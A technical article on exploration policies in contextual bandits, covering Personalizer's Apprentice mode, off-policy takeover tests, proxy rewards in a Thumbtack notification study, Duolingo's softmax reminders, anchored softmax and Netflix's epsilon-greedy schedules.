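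Microsoft's *How Personalizer works* described exploration as selecting an action other than the model's top one, whereas the usual random draw can also land on the top action. With four actions and an exploration setting of 20 percent, Microsoft's wording implies a probability of 0.80 for the top action and 0.067 for each of the others, while the usual formula gives 0.85 and 0.05. Vowpal Wabbit follows the usual formula, so the wording was probably a simplification. An analyst who took it literally would weight each explored reward by 15 instead of 20, which is a good reason to use the logged propensity rather than reconstruct it from the setting.

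Personalizer decided on each call whether to explore, so the same person could get a random action on one visit and the model's choice on the next. Microsoft told customers not to make their application behave differently when the service was exploring. If a shop displayed explored products in smaller type, for example, they would get fewer clicks because of the type size, and the model would learn to avoid them.

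### How Apprentice mode worked

A new Personalizer resource started with a blank model, whose choices would have been poor. *Apprentice mode* was Microsoft's answer to this. It worked as follows:

1. The application chose an action with its existing logic, as it always had.
2. It sent the Rank call with that action first in the list.
3. Personalizer returned the first action, whatever its own model would have picked, and the application showed it.
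4. The model trained to predict the application's choice from the context and the features of the actions.
5. The operator watched how well the model matched the application and, when the match was good enough, changed a setting from Apprentice to Online. The calls stayed the same.

Microsoft recommended switching at a match of 60 to 80 percent, though its *Configure the Personalizer learning behavior* gives a rolling average of 75 to 85 percent. Customers could also replay historical events through Apprentice mode, and Microsoft estimated that reaching 60 to 80 percent might take about 50,000 of them. It cautioned that historical data is often noisier and less complete than live data, and so a poor guide to how the model would perform online.

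Switching from Apprentice mode to Online mode changed both π0 and ε0 in the epsilon-greedy formula at once. π0 went from the incumbent to the learned policy, and ε0 went from zero to the customer's percentage.

A bad model could not harm users before the switch because it had no influence on what they saw. The remaining risk was in the integration, since the application displayed whatever Personalizer returned. If a programmer put the wrong action first in the list, users would see it.

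The same design limits what the model can learn. It is trained to match the incumbent's choices, so at best it can copy them perfectly. Microsoft stated that the model could approximate the application's performance but "never exceed" it. The documentation is inconsistent about whether rewards affected training. One page says Apprentice mode learns from the rewards of the default action, while the configuration page says Reward calls had no effect on training. The discrepancy makes little difference to this limit, because neither version provides evidence about actions the incumbent didn't take.

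A model trained to imitate the incumbent can sometimes outperform it. Suppose the incumbent picks the best action for each type of visitor 80 percent of the time and makes random mistakes otherwise. A model that learns the most common choice for each type will pick the best action every time, so it earns more reward while matching the incumbent on only 80 percent of visits. This gain is incidental, because the model is trained only to match the incumbent, and it will also copy any mistake the incumbent makes consistently.

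Apprentice mode was more useful as a check on the data. If the model can't predict the application's choices, the features may be missing, malformed or too similar across actions, and developers can fix them before the model's choices reach users. If the match rate was still below 60 to 80 percent after two weeks, Microsoft suggested adding more distinctive features or temporarily sending fewer than ten actions per call.

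A low match can also occur without any fault in the system, because editors may choose stories for reasons that no feature records. Microsoft warned that Apprentice mode might have difficulty with news and entertainment for this reason. It suggested switching to Online mode for a trial period or an A/B test, or asking the editors what influences them and adding their answers as features. But if one of the features flags the story the editors have already chosen as their lead, the model can match their choices perfectly without learning anything about readers.

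### What a 70 percent match leaves open

Microsoft describes the dashboard's measure of matching as a ratio between the application's average reward and the average reward Personalizer would potentially have reached, over the most recent 1,000 events. This differs from the share of decisions on which the model and the application agreed. In Apprentice mode, rewards are recorded only for the application's own choices, so the service can credit the model with a reward only when the two agree. This is presumably why the ratio couldn't pass 100 percent.

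This makes the measure noisy when rewards are rare. At a click rate of 5 percent, 1,000 events contain about 50 clicks. If the model would have matched 70 percent of them, the ratio will usually fall between 57 and 83 percent, so it can move across Microsoft's entire 60-to-80 range without any change in the model. Counting agreements over all 1,000 events would be accurate to about 3 points.

Even an exact figure wouldn't show whether the switch was a good idea. Suppose the incumbent gets clicks from 5 percent of a site's visitors, and the model agrees with it on 70 percent of visits. On the other 30 percent, the model's choices might have a click rate of 2 percent or 8 percent. If the incumbent does equally well on both groups of visits, the model's overall click rate would be 4.1 percent in the first case and 5.9 percent in the second, but the Apprentice log would look the same in both.

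A model that agrees with the incumbent on 70 percent of visits can lose at most the clicks on the other 30 percent, which here is 1.5 points out of 5, not counting clicks lost to exploration. At 95 percent agreement, the limit is a quarter of a point. The threshold therefore gives some protection against a disaster, provided that future visitors resemble past ones, but it isn't evidence that the model is an improvement. Microsoft acknowledged this, writing that Apprentice mode "isn't an effective way of measuring the impact" on average reward. An A/B test in Apprentice mode wouldn't help, because both groups would get the incumbent's action, so customers had to go Online to find out whether the model was better.

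### Requiring evidence of a gain

An operator can instead make the change in stages. The operator first keeps the incumbent as the default policy π0 but raises ε0 above zero, so that a small share of visitors get random actions. The operator then trains a new policy on the resulting log, and replaces the incumbent only if the lower confidence bound on the new policy's gain over it is above zero.

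The gain can be estimated with inverse propensity weights. For each decision t in the log, calculate

D_t = [1{π(x_t) = a_t} − 1{π_inc(x_t) = a_t}] · r_t / p_t,

where π is the learned policy and π_inc the incumbent. The average of the D_t is the estimated gain per visitor, G. With s as their standard deviation and N as the number of decisions, an approximate 95 percent lower bound is

G − 1.645 · s / √N.

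When the two policies would choose the same action, the terms in the bracket cancel and D_t is zero. Apprentice mode rewards these matches, but they contribute nothing to the comparison.

If the site with a 5 percent click rate has four actions and an exploration rate of 20 percent, the incumbent's action has a propensity of 0.85 and each other action 0.05. If the learned policy disagrees with the incumbent on 15,000 of 50,000 logged visits, the random draw picks the learned policy's choice on about 750 of them. At a click rate of 8 percent, those 750 visits produce 60 clicks. Each click is weighted by 20, the inverse of its propensity, so they count as 1,200. The incumbent's clicks on the same 15,000 visits count as 750 after weighting. The difference of 450 clicks over 50,000 visits is a gain of 0.9 percentage points.

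The table below shows the test for this policy at two sample sizes and for the worse policy from the earlier example, assuming each estimate equals its true value.

| | Better policy, 10,000 visitors | Better policy, 50,000 visitors | Worse policy, 50,000 visitors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with the incumbent | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Clicks on the learned policy's differing choices | 12 | 60 | 15 |
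| Estimated gain, in percentage points | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Lower bound | −0.26 | 0.38 | −1.17 |
| Policy that runs next | Incumbent | Learned | Incumbent |

Because the estimates vary, with 50,000 visitors a policy this much better would pass about nine times in ten, and one exactly as good as the incumbent would pass about one time in twenty.

Unlike running in Apprentice mode, collecting this evidence loses clicks. If random choice gets a click rate of 4 percent, exploring at 20 percent loses about 100 of the 2,500 clicks that the incumbent would have earned from those 50,000 visitors. That loss seems worth accepting to avoid the worse policy, which would lose 450 clicks over the same number of visitors even before exploration.

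Jagerman and colleagues' switching test is stricter because it bounds the two policies' rewards separately. With the same kind of bounds, it would need about 31,000 visitors before the better policy could be expected to pass, while a test that bounds the difference in reward would need about 17,000. The difference is easier to estimate precisely because the two policies make so many of the same decisions.

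In either case, the operator should test the policy on decisions it didn't train on, since a model can fit noise in its training data. An operator who repeats the test every day also needs confidence intervals that stay valid under repeated checking, like the ones Karampatziakis and colleagues developed.

The test should continue after the switch to Online mode, with the learned policy now making the choices and the incumbent being tested against it. Personalizer made this fairly easy because the application's calls stayed the same and still listed its own choice first. Microsoft also recommended Apprentice mode after major changes to the features, so switching back was a normal use of the setting. An operator could therefore restore the incumbent quickly, as long as someone had maintained its logic.

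### Intervals that are narrow and wrong

The lower bound is reliable only if the interval and the reward behind it are. In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026), Lee, Dash and two colleagues at Thumbtack, an online marketplace, examine both in their system for sending push notifications. The system chose among about five messages, and its goal was a *conversion*, such as a purchase or booking, within 30 days. That is too long to wait for a model that has to learn from day to day, so the team trained it on a *proxy*, a quicker signal that should move in the same direction.

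The data came from a test lasting several weeks, in which part of the audience received messages at random. The earlier decisions were used for training and the later ones for evaluation. The paper calls the deployment an anecdote, because five messages and one test are too little for firm conclusions. It also checks each problem on synthetic data and public datasets, where estimates could be compared with a known answer.

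With five equally likely messages, a policy that always picks one message in a given context agrees with the log only about one time in five, which leaves little data for detecting a small gain. Suppose 2 percent of users convert, and a new policy that never agrees with the old one raises this to 2.1 percent. The lower bound on the gain could be expected to exceed zero only after about 550,000 notifications. Once the intervals were computed correctly, no candidate reward in the deployment led to a policy that beat the one already in service.

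Incorrect confidence intervals can make every candidate look significant on the same data. The paper recommends the *bootstrap*, in which the analyst repeats the estimate on many resampled copies of the log and takes the range covering the middle 95 percent of results. It warns against putting an ordinary confidence interval around the average of those results. An interval that treats the copies as independent data shrinks as the analyst draws more of them, even with no new observations.

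The *direct method* is a more tempting way to get narrow intervals. The analyst trains a model to predict rewards, then averages its predictions for the actions the new policy would take. This uses all the data, but any systematic error in the model carries over into the estimate. In one test on synthetic data, it had the narrowest interval of the methods compared, about 0.017 wide, but the largest error, about 0.10. Increasing the sample from 500 to 50,000 didn't reduce the error.

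Another test used records from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion retailer, with about 10,000 impressions and 80 products. The direct method put a policy's click rate between 0.438 and 0.474 percent, while the reference value was 0.420 percent. The interval for methods using propensities was about 20 times wider and included the reference value. This example is less convincing if the reference value comes from a sample of about 10,000 impressions, because it would then rest on only 42 clicks, and its margin of error would cover the direct method's whole interval.

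A dataset on forest types gives cleaner evidence. The seven types serve as actions, and a policy earns a reward for naming the right one. Every example is labeled, so any policy's true value can be calculated exactly. The true value was 0.729, but the direct method's interval ran from 0.679 to 0.688. Methods using propensities had intervals about six times wider, which contained the true value. The direct method underestimated the policy here, so its error can lead a team to reject a good replacement as well as approve a bad one.

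For most comparisons, Lee and colleagues use a *doubly robust* estimate. It starts with the model's predictions and uses propensity weights to correct them where the log has a matching action. The estimate is unbiased if either the model or the propensities are right, and the propensities are known when the system chose its messages at random.

### A same-day reward that pointed the wrong way

The most serious problem in the deployment was the reward. The system had been learning from a same-day signal that was positively correlated with conversions across users but negatively correlated across messages, with a rank correlation of about −0.8. The messages that did best on the day tended to have the lowest conversion rates 30 days later.

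Suppose keen customers open most notifications and also buy more, so opening and buying are correlated across users. A vague message might still get more opens than a plain reminder about an unfinished booking, while the reminder leads to more bookings. Statisticians call this reversal a *surrogate paradox*. Because a bandit chooses between messages, the comparison between messages matters here, not the correlation across users.

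With only five messages, the evidence for a reversal is limited. If the two orderings were unrelated, a correlation of −0.8 or lower would occur by chance about one time in 15. Lee and colleagues treat the reversal as a warning sign, not proof, and add that measuring the signal over a longer period made the correlation positive.

They then built a synthetic version to measure how much harm such a reward could do. The messages had true conversion rates from 10 to 30 percent, and they gave the worst message the largest artificial boost to its proxy reward. The proxy's correlation with conversions was still 0.77 across users, but it was −1 across messages. A policy that maximized the proxy chose the message with a 10 percent conversion rate, while choosing at random would have averaged 20 percent and the best message would have reached 30 percent.

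The forest data show that an ordinary modeling decision can have the same effect. The experiment used a classifier's confidence as the proxy and gave rare forest types more and more weight in training, a common way to handle unbalanced data. It then compared the resulting policy with always naming the single best type.

| Strength of the reweighting | Policy's accuracy relative to the best single action | Correlation across actions | Correlation across individual cases |
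| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +50% | 1.0 | not given |
| 2 | −27% | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 4 | −83% | −0.82 | not given |

Lee and colleagues emphasize that comparing actions exposes the problem earlier than comparing individual cases. That is true at a strength of 3, where the correlation across actions had become negative while the correlation across cases was still 0.05. But at a strength of 2, the policy was already doing 27 percent worse than a single fixed action, even though both correlations were positive. Their rule is to stop when the correlation across actions is clearly negative and otherwise to run a live test. The live test is necessary because a reward can do considerable harm before its correlation changes sign.

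A backwards reward also invalidates the takeover test. If the reward in D_t is the same-day signal, a policy that favors the worst messages will show a gain, and more data will only raise the lower bound on that gain. The test has to use conversions, even if the model trains on a faster signal.

### Why the deployment kept its incumbent

A proxy reward can favor the right policy and still be observed too rarely for fast learning. A test on synthetic data compared two rewards with the same best policy, one observed after every decision and the other after only 10 percent of them. Both led to the best policy when the learner trained on the full log, but when the log was replayed step by step, with the learner updating as it went, the frequent reward was 50 percentage points ahead early on. In the deployment, learning also seemed faster with the more frequent reward, though the intervals overlapped.

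The choice of comparison also matters. In the deployment, only the policy that chose a message for each user beat random messages, but the estimated benefit of personalizing over sending everyone the single best message was about zero. Lee and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic users who all responded in the same way. A personalized policy still beat random choice by 11.6 percent, entirely because it had learned to avoid the weaker messages. In 31 percent of the runs, the message that looked best in training wasn't the best in the evaluation data, so a company relying on a single message could easily have picked the wrong one. A policy that spreads its choices partly avoids that mistake, but a simpler system might provide the same advantage.

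A standard test can also miss the benefit of personalization. In another synthetic test, each message was best for an equal share of users, so every message had the same average results and a standard test found no difference (p = 0.75). But a personalized policy doubled the conversion rate.

The deployment results gave the team a good reason to drop the same-day reward but didn't prove that any replacement would beat the existing policy. The paper therefore recommends removing that reward while monitoring conversions and keeping an incumbent policy to fall back on. The policy in service was apparently also learned and personalized. The team knew how it performed, but it was a less independent safeguard than a hand-written rule or an editor's choice, since the faulty reward may have shaped it.

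The delay weakens this fallback. If the team launches a new policy on 1 March, it won't have complete 30-day results for the first day's messages until 31 March. More traffic makes those results more precise but doesn't make them arrive sooner. Reacting earlier means relying on a quick signal, which is what failed before. A bad policy could therefore run for a month before the monitor has complete conversion data, so an operator would do well to limit any new policy to a small share of users until then. Delays also slow learning. In the synthetic tests, a learner whose rewards arrived 14 days late still hadn't settled on a good policy after 60 days.

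The team later used its chosen reward in a new live test with five messages. The default policy was again a learned one, LinUCB, which favors messages whose predicted reward is high or uncertain. The system also sent 10 percent of notifications uniformly at random, so every message had at least a 2 percent chance of being sent. Data from the random share partly confirmed the earlier concern, because a one-day reward would have promoted messages that ranked in the middle or at the bottom after 25 days. Adding user sessions to the reward roughly tripled the share of users who provided a learning signal but did not change the resulting policy.

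Overall, the new system produced no measurable business gain. The paper attributes this to the messages being too similar for the users who generated most conversions. In the one segment where the messages did differ, the learned policy beat random assignment by 43 percent, though the paper describes this finding as exploratory. The live test didn't randomize users between the old and new rewards, so it can't show how much the change of reward helped.

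## Duolingo's reminders: choice weighted by score

Duolingo, the language-learning app, used softmax to choose among push messages several years before Thumbtack's test. *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications* (2020), by Duolingo researchers Yancey and Settles, describes a system that scored each practice reminder and sent the better-scoring ones more often.

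According to Duolingo's *hi its duo the ai behind the meme*, the app's incumbent policy was to draw reminders at random from a pool of pre-written templates, each of which had first done well in an experiment on a small number of learners. Softmax with λ = 0 also draws at random, so setting λ to zero would have restored the incumbent exactly, even though Duolingo's default had become a learned policy of choosing the top-scoring reminder. Unlike the editors' ordering at MSN, this incumbent didn't depend on anyone's daily work.

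### How Duolingo scored a reminder

The engineers began with data on about 200 million reminders sent over five weeks. The data, which Duolingo Research later published, record which template each learner got and whether the learner completed a lesson within two hours.

A plain success rate for each template would have been misleading. Some reminders make sense only for certain people, such as learners who have bet on keeping up a *streak* of daily practice, and those people tend to practise whatever message they get. Yancey and Settles therefore compared each template with the other reminders that the app sent when that template was also eligible:

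s = (μ₊ − μ₋) / μ₋

Here μ₊ is the success rate when the app sent the template, and μ₋ is the success rate when the template was eligible but the app sent something else. Suppose 30 percent of learners complete a lesson after the streak reminder, and 30 percent of similar learners do so after other reminders. Suppose also that a general reminder succeeds 12.6 percent of the time, against 12 percent for its alternatives. The streak reminder scores 0 and the general reminder scores 0.05, even though the streak reminder has a much higher success rate.

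The scores differed by the language being learned. A template reading "Time for [language]" worked very well for people learning Chinese but usually wasn't the best for people learning English.

Reminders also wear out. The data confirmed the engineers' guess that a message works better on someone who hasn't seen it before, which is a problem for an ordinary bandit algorithm, since it finds the best option and keeps repeating it. Duolingo subtracted a penalty that fades as time passes:

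adjusted score = s − γ · 2^(−d/h)

where d is the number of days since this learner last got the template, γ is the size of the penalty at the start, and h is the number of days it takes to halve. The company took the shape of this curve from its model of how people forget words. If γ were 0.04 and h were 10 days, a template with a score of 0.05 would drop to about 0.013 the day after its use. It would take ten days to climb back level with a fresh template scoring 0.03.

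The system then applied softmax to the adjusted scores of the templates eligible for that learner that day. Two learners could therefore have quite different probabilities of getting the same reminder, so the propensity had to be calculated for each decision.

Even if λ were so large that the app always chose the top-scoring template, the penalty would still make it rotate through its templates. But that rotation wouldn't be random, so an analyst couldn't use it for IPS.

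### What the live test found

In live tests, the algorithm increased daily active users by 0.5 percent and new-user retention by 2 percent compared with what Yancey and Settles call "a strong baseline". The baseline was presumably the old random draw, which was strong because every template in the pool had already passed a test.

As at MSN, the test compared whole systems, so the measured gain already accounts for any reward lost to exploration, since users in the test also received some lower-scoring reminders. The algorithm learned from responses within two hours, the kind of quick signal that misled the system Lee and colleagues studied. It is reassuring, then, that the live test measured whether people kept using the app.

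Half a percent is a small effect, but it was worthwhile for an app as large as Duolingo, which credited the system with helping tens of thousands of new learners return to their lessons.

Some of Duolingo's later gains came from decisions this algorithm didn't make. Hansen (2025), a former lead of the notifications team, describes more than 100 experiments launched over nine months. In one, the team stopped sending certain notifications to people who had already extended their streak that day. This cut over 11 million notifications a day and added a record number of daily active users for a single experiment. Another experiment kept non-urgent notifications at least 30 minutes apart and also increased the number of users. An algorithm that only picks a reminder's wording can't learn that sending nothing would be better, because sending nothing isn't one of its available actions.

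### How much exploration a given λ produces

An operator who sets ε0 to 5 percent in epsilon-greedy knows that 5 percent of decisions will be random, whereas the amount of exploration in softmax depends on the scores as well as on λ. The table shows three actions with scores of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.02, assuming these are also their true click rates.

| | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
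| Probability of the action scoring 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Probability of the action scoring 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Probability of the action scoring 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.0003 |
| Click rate of the mixture | 0.068 | 0.077 | 0.098 |
| IPS weight on the worst action | 3.1 | 5.0 | 3,400 |

The first column matters in practice because λ defaults to 1 in Vowpal Wabbit's *cb_explore_adf_softmax.cc*. With click rates like these, that is almost the same as choosing at random.

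The action probabilities depend only on λ times the differences between scores. Recording the same click rates as percentages (10, 8 and 2) makes a λ of 10 behave as a λ of 1,000 did before, and the runner-up's probability falls from 0.36 to about two in a billion. At λ = 100, that probability would be too small for an ordinary 32-bit number, so the computer would store it as zero and exploration would stop. Adding a constant to every score doesn't affect exploration, but multiplying every score does, as when a shop switches its rewards from dollars to cents. Epsilon-greedy avoids this problem because it uses the scores only to identify the top action.

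Duolingo's scores partly avoid this problem because they are relative. If learners complete half as many lessons in August, the absolute differences between templates may halve too, but the relative differences stay the same, and so does the amount of exploration. Relative scores also tend to be small. Two reminders scoring 0.05 and 0.03 get probabilities in the ratio 1.2 to 1 at λ = 10, and 7.4 to 1 at λ = 100.

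A high λ makes the system slow to correct a score that is too low. At λ = 100, a site with 1,000 decisions a day would try the third action about twice a week. If that action's score of 0.02 came from an unlucky start and its true click rate were 12 percent, it would be the best action, but the site would wait about a month for its next click.

The low probability of showing the third action also makes its click rate hard to estimate from the log. In a million decisions, the system shows that action about 295 times, which produces about six clicks at a click rate of 2 percent. IPS weights each click by about 3,400, so one click more or less changes the estimated click rate by about a third of a percentage point.

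### Adding a floor

The usual remedy is a probability floor. Vowpal Wabbit's softmax explorer accepts an ε alongside λ, but ε defaults to zero, so the operator has to set it. The code in *explore_internal.h* then raises any probability below ε/|A| to that level and scales the others down to keep the total at 1. With ε at 5 percent and three actions, the floor is 0.0167.

The next table uses the same three actions. Its last column shows epsilon-greedy with enough exploration to lose as many clicks as softmax with the floor.

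| | Softmax, λ = 100 | The same with a 5% floor | Epsilon-greedy, 5% | Epsilon-greedy, 11% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the best action | 0.881 | 0.866 | 0.967 | 0.926 |
| Probability of the runner-up | 0.119 | 0.117 | 0.017 | 0.037 |
| Probability of the worst action | 0.0003 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.037 |
| IPS weight on the worst action | 3,400 | 60 | 60 | 27 |
| Clicks lost per million decisions | 2,400 | 3,700 | 1,700 | 3,700 |

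The floor loses about 1,300 clicks per million but cuts the largest weight from 3,400 to 60, which is worthwhile for anyone who intends to reuse the log.

Epsilon-greedy gets the same floor with less than half the total loss, but softmax collects seven times as much data on the runner-up. When both lose the same number of clicks, softmax shows the runner-up about three times as often as epsilon-greedy does and the worst action less than half as often. Softmax is therefore better for finding out which of the top two actions should win, but epsilon-greedy is the better choice if the model may have badly misjudged the third.

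The floor in this code is approximate because the scaling can push a probability just above the floor slightly below it. With probabilities of 0.89, 0.105 and 0.005 and a floor of 0.1, the middle action ends up at 0.095. This is another reason to rely on the logged propensity. Vowpal Wabbit's function for mixing in a uniform share never goes below the floor but loses slightly more clicks here, about 1,500 per million.

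### Anchoring softmax to an incumbent

Few companies have an existing policy as convenient as Duolingo's. If a site's editors or rules favour certain actions, setting λ = 0 would discard that knowledge and show every action equally often. A small change to softmax fixes this.

The idea is to look for probabilities p that earn a high expected score without moving far from the incumbent π0. The standard measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, KL(p‖π0) = Σ p(a)·log(p(a)/π0(a)), which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they separate. In each context, the system chooses p to maximise

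Σ p(a)·s(a) − (1/λ)·KL(p‖π0),

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. Write ν for the multiplier on that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to p(a) to zero gives

s(a) − (1/λ)·[log(p(a)/π0(a)) + 1] − ν = 0.

Solving for p(a), and collecting everything that is the same for all actions into one constant, leaves

p(a) = π0(a)·exp(λ·s(a)) / Σ_b π0(b)·exp(λ·s(b)).

The system multiplies each action's probability under the incumbent policy, π0, by its softmax weight, then rescales the results to sum to 1. At λ = 0 every weight is 1, so the system follows π0 exactly. If π0 is uniform, it cancels and leaves ordinary softmax. Duolingo's system was therefore anchored to a uniform policy without any special design.

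Suppose the incumbent chooses the three actions above with probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, for a click rate of 7.9 percent. At λ = 10, the mixture's probabilities are 0.12, 0.85 and 0.03, and the click rate is 8.1 percent. At λ = 100, the probabilities are 0.465, 0.535 and less than 0.0001, and the click rate is 8.9 percent. An operator can move gradually from the incumbent to the learned policy by raising λ, whereas Personalizer switched in one step when it changed from Apprentice to Online mode.

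For small λ, the gain over the incumbent is approximately λ times the covariance between the scores and the true rewards across actions, weighted by π0. So a small λ helps if better actions tend to score higher, and hurts if they tend to score lower. This is close to the check Lee and colleagues recommend for a proxy reward. A reward as backwards as the one in their deployment would probably do slight harm at any small λ.

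The possible harm is also limited. If all the scores lie within a range of width R, no action's probability can fall below exp(−λR) times its probability under the incumbent. If rewards are never negative, the mixture therefore earns at least that share of the incumbent's reward, however wrong the scores are. For R = 0.08, the share is 92 percent at λ = 1 but only 45 percent at λ = 10. The software has to clip the scores to the range, since a bug could otherwise produce values far outside it.

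A λ small enough to guarantee 95 percent of the incumbent's reward would raise the click rate in the example by less than 0.2 percent of its value, which limits the guarantee's usefulness. It is more useful to increase λ in steps and repeat the takeover test at each step.

Anchored softmax never tries an action that the incumbent never takes, because p(a) is zero at every λ when π0(a) is zero. If the incumbent always makes the same choice in the same context, as a hand-written rule does, p equals π0 whatever the scores are, and the system learns nothing about the alternatives. The operator has to add some random choice first. Vowpal Wabbit's floor function can either raise the probability of these excluded actions along with the rest or leave it at zero. Leaving it at zero makes sense if the incumbent excludes the actions for a good reason, such as a safety rule, while raising it makes sense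 if nobody had thought of trying them.

Developers of language models use a similar KL penalty when they train them on answers that a computer can check. *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* cites evidence that such training mostly shifts probability towards correct answers the model could already produce. Other studies found that the training can extend what the model can do, and the paper does not settle the disagreement.

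### Why one λ for every action can fail

A fixed λ has the same drawback as a fixed ε0. In the first table, λ = 100 loses 2,400 clicks per million although the scores are exactly right. In language model training, the usual measure of regret with a KL penalty combines the loss from learning with the loss from the policy's deliberate randomness. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) separates the two by measuring regret at temperature zero. On a live site, this distinction helps to diagnose a loss, but visitors receive the random choices, so the operator bears both losses.

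One solution is to raise λ over time, but *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right*, by Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile, Lugosi and Neu, shows why it is hard to find a rate that works.

If λ rises too slowly, softmax picks worse actions too often. With two actions whose mean rewards differ by Δ, it picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + exp(λΔ)), even when its estimates of both means are exact. To keep regret over T decisions to the order of log(T)/Δ, λ has to grow at least as fast as log(tΔ²)/Δ, where t is the number of decisions so far. For headlines with click rates of 10 and 8 percent, that is about 300 after a million decisions. If λ rises only as 2·log t, it is 28 by then, and the system still shows the worse headline 37 percent of the time.

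Raising λ too fast can lock the system into the worse action. The proof uses one action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and a better one that gives 1 with probability 0.5 + Δ and 0 otherwise. If the better action gives 0 on its first trial, its average is 0.5 below the other's, and its chance of being tried at decision t is 1/(1 + exp(λ/2)). When λ grows faster than 2·log t, the sum of these chances over all future decisions is finite, so there is a positive probability that the system never tries the better action again. With Δ = 0.1 and λ = 3·log t, starting after one trial of each action, this happens in about 12 percent of runs, and each of those runs permanently loses an average of 0.1 per decision.

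A small gap thus requires λ to rise much faster than 2·log t, but raising it that fast is dangerous after an unlucky start. The paper concludes that any monotone schedule, one that moves λ in a single direction, is suboptimal. That is slightly too strong, because λ never falls in the paper's own working schedule, which holds λ at 1 for a long period of nearly random choice and then raises it abruptly to log(tΔ²)/Δ. This schedule works because the length of the first period depends on the gap and on the total number of decisions T, which an operator rarely knows in advance. With two actions and T at a million, the formula for that length gives 120,000 decisions for a gap of 0.1 and three million, more than the whole run, for a gap of 0.02.

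*Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration*, the corrected version of softmax, gives each action its own amount of randomness. A system can reproduce the ordinary softmax probabilities exactly by adding independent random noise to each score and taking the action with the highest total. The noise is drawn from a skewed bell-shaped distribution called the *Gumbel* and multiplied by 1/λ, so it has the same width for every action. Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration replaces 1/λ with C/√N, where N is the number of times the system has tried that action and C reflects how much rewards vary.

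For rewards between 0 and 1, C can be 0.5. An action with ten trials then gets noise of width 0.16, and one with ten thousand trials gets 0.005. The little-tried action often ranks first by chance, while the score of the well-tried one stays close to its average reward. Because the noise shrinks with more trials, the operator doesn't need to schedule λ or know the gap in advance. With K actions, regret is at most of order K·log²(T)/Δ, somewhat above the best achievable rate, which grows with log T.

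The correction's probabilities have no simple formula, so deployed software that logs propensities has to compute them numerically for every decision. The theory also covers only actions without contexts, where N is an adequate measure of how much evidence there is about an action. With contexts, N can overstate the evidence, since a reminder may have gone out a million times but only rarely to people learning Korean.

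*Almost Boltzmann Exploration* (2019) takes a simpler approach by adding pure exploration to softmax. The amount can be arbitrarily small, but it must be above zero for the regret bounds to hold. This gives some theoretical support for the probability floor, which many operators would want anyway to make their logged data more useful.

A low λ can also make the system easier to analyse. Because a learner's choices shape its own data, a badly fitting model may keep the policy from ever converging. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that softmax with two common ways of estimating scores does converge if the temperature is high enough, even when the model is wrong, though not necessarily to a good policy.

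*Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* proves that ordinary softmax with a single rising λ still works well when there are many actions and enough of them are close to the best possible, because when softmax doesn't choose the top action, it tends to choose another good one. The regret grows roughly as m + T/m for m actions, which is near the best achievable when m is about the square root of T.

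Duolingo's pool resembles this in that every template had passed a test. But the pool is far too small, since the square root of 200 million reminders is about 14,000, surely more templates than the company had written. The paper's simulations may be more relevant to a small pool. In them, starting each action from a prior estimate of its quality, even a noisy one, beat trying every action once before scoring began, although the advantage appeared when there were many actions. Duolingo already had such estimates from the experiments it used to admit each template to the pool.

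## Netflix's study of new titles: how much to explore, and when

A streaming service has a week or two to learn who likes a new title before interest fades. The schedules in the theoretical papers are designed for a much longer run and a model that updates after every decision. In *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration*, Che of Columbia Business School and three Netflix researchers look for exploration rates that suit a short launch. They keep epsilon-greedy but let the rate change from day to day, replacing the fixed ε0 with a schedule ε_1, ε_2, ….

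The default policy in Netflix's study is the learned policy, which starts untrained. The study includes no existing policy for the system to fall back on. The study is also a simulation built from old film ratings, so no Netflix customer saw its choices.

### Why a fixed rate suits a launch badly

Platforms can add uniform exploration to any model, but more refined methods require an estimate of how uncertain each prediction is, which large recommendation models usually don't provide.

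Few platforms can update their models after every click. *Practical Bandits* (2023), a tutorial by van den Akker, Jeunen and other practitioners at Netflix, Spotify, Amazon and elsewhere, reports that updates typically happen in batches at regular intervals. With daily batches, data collected on Monday first affects recommendations on Tuesday.

The timing of exploration therefore matters. Suppose 5,000 people each see one of five new titles during a five-day launch, with 5 percent arriving on day 1, 35 percent on day 2, and 20 percent on each of the other days. A fixed ε0 of 5 percent gives 250 people a random title, as does a rule that explores with everyone on day 1 and nobody afterwards. The table shows how many random observations the model has at the start of each day.

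| Day | Viewers | Fixed rate of 5% | Everyone on day 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,750 | about 12 | 250 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 100 | 250 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 150 | 250 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 200 | 250 |

With the fixed rate, the choices on the busiest day depend on about 12 random observations. The fixed rate also explores when exploration loses the most reward. On day 1 the model has no data, so its top choice is no better than a random one and exploring with everyone loses no reward. By day 5 the model is fairly good, and each random draw loses some reward.

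The day-1 rule is the simplest form of *explore-then-commit*, which chooses at random until it has used up a budget of B viewers and then follows the learned policy. If n_t viewers arrive on day t, the exploration rate for that day is the remaining budget divided by n_t, or 1 if the budget covers all of that day's viewers.

The table counts only random observations because Che and colleagues train the model only on those, which they describe as common practice. They report that including the other data didn't change the overall findings.

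### Choosing the rates by calculation

The method treats the schedule as something to calculate before the launch:

1. Describe each viewer by a list of numbers x, taken from past ratings, and each new title a by an unknown list θ_a. The expected rating is the product x·θ_a. Before the launch, assume that each θ_a comes from a normal distribution centred on zero.
2. For any proposed schedule, work out how precisely the system would know each θ_a by each later day. In this model, the precision depends on who sees each title at random and not on the ratings they give, so a computer can simulate the launch in advance.
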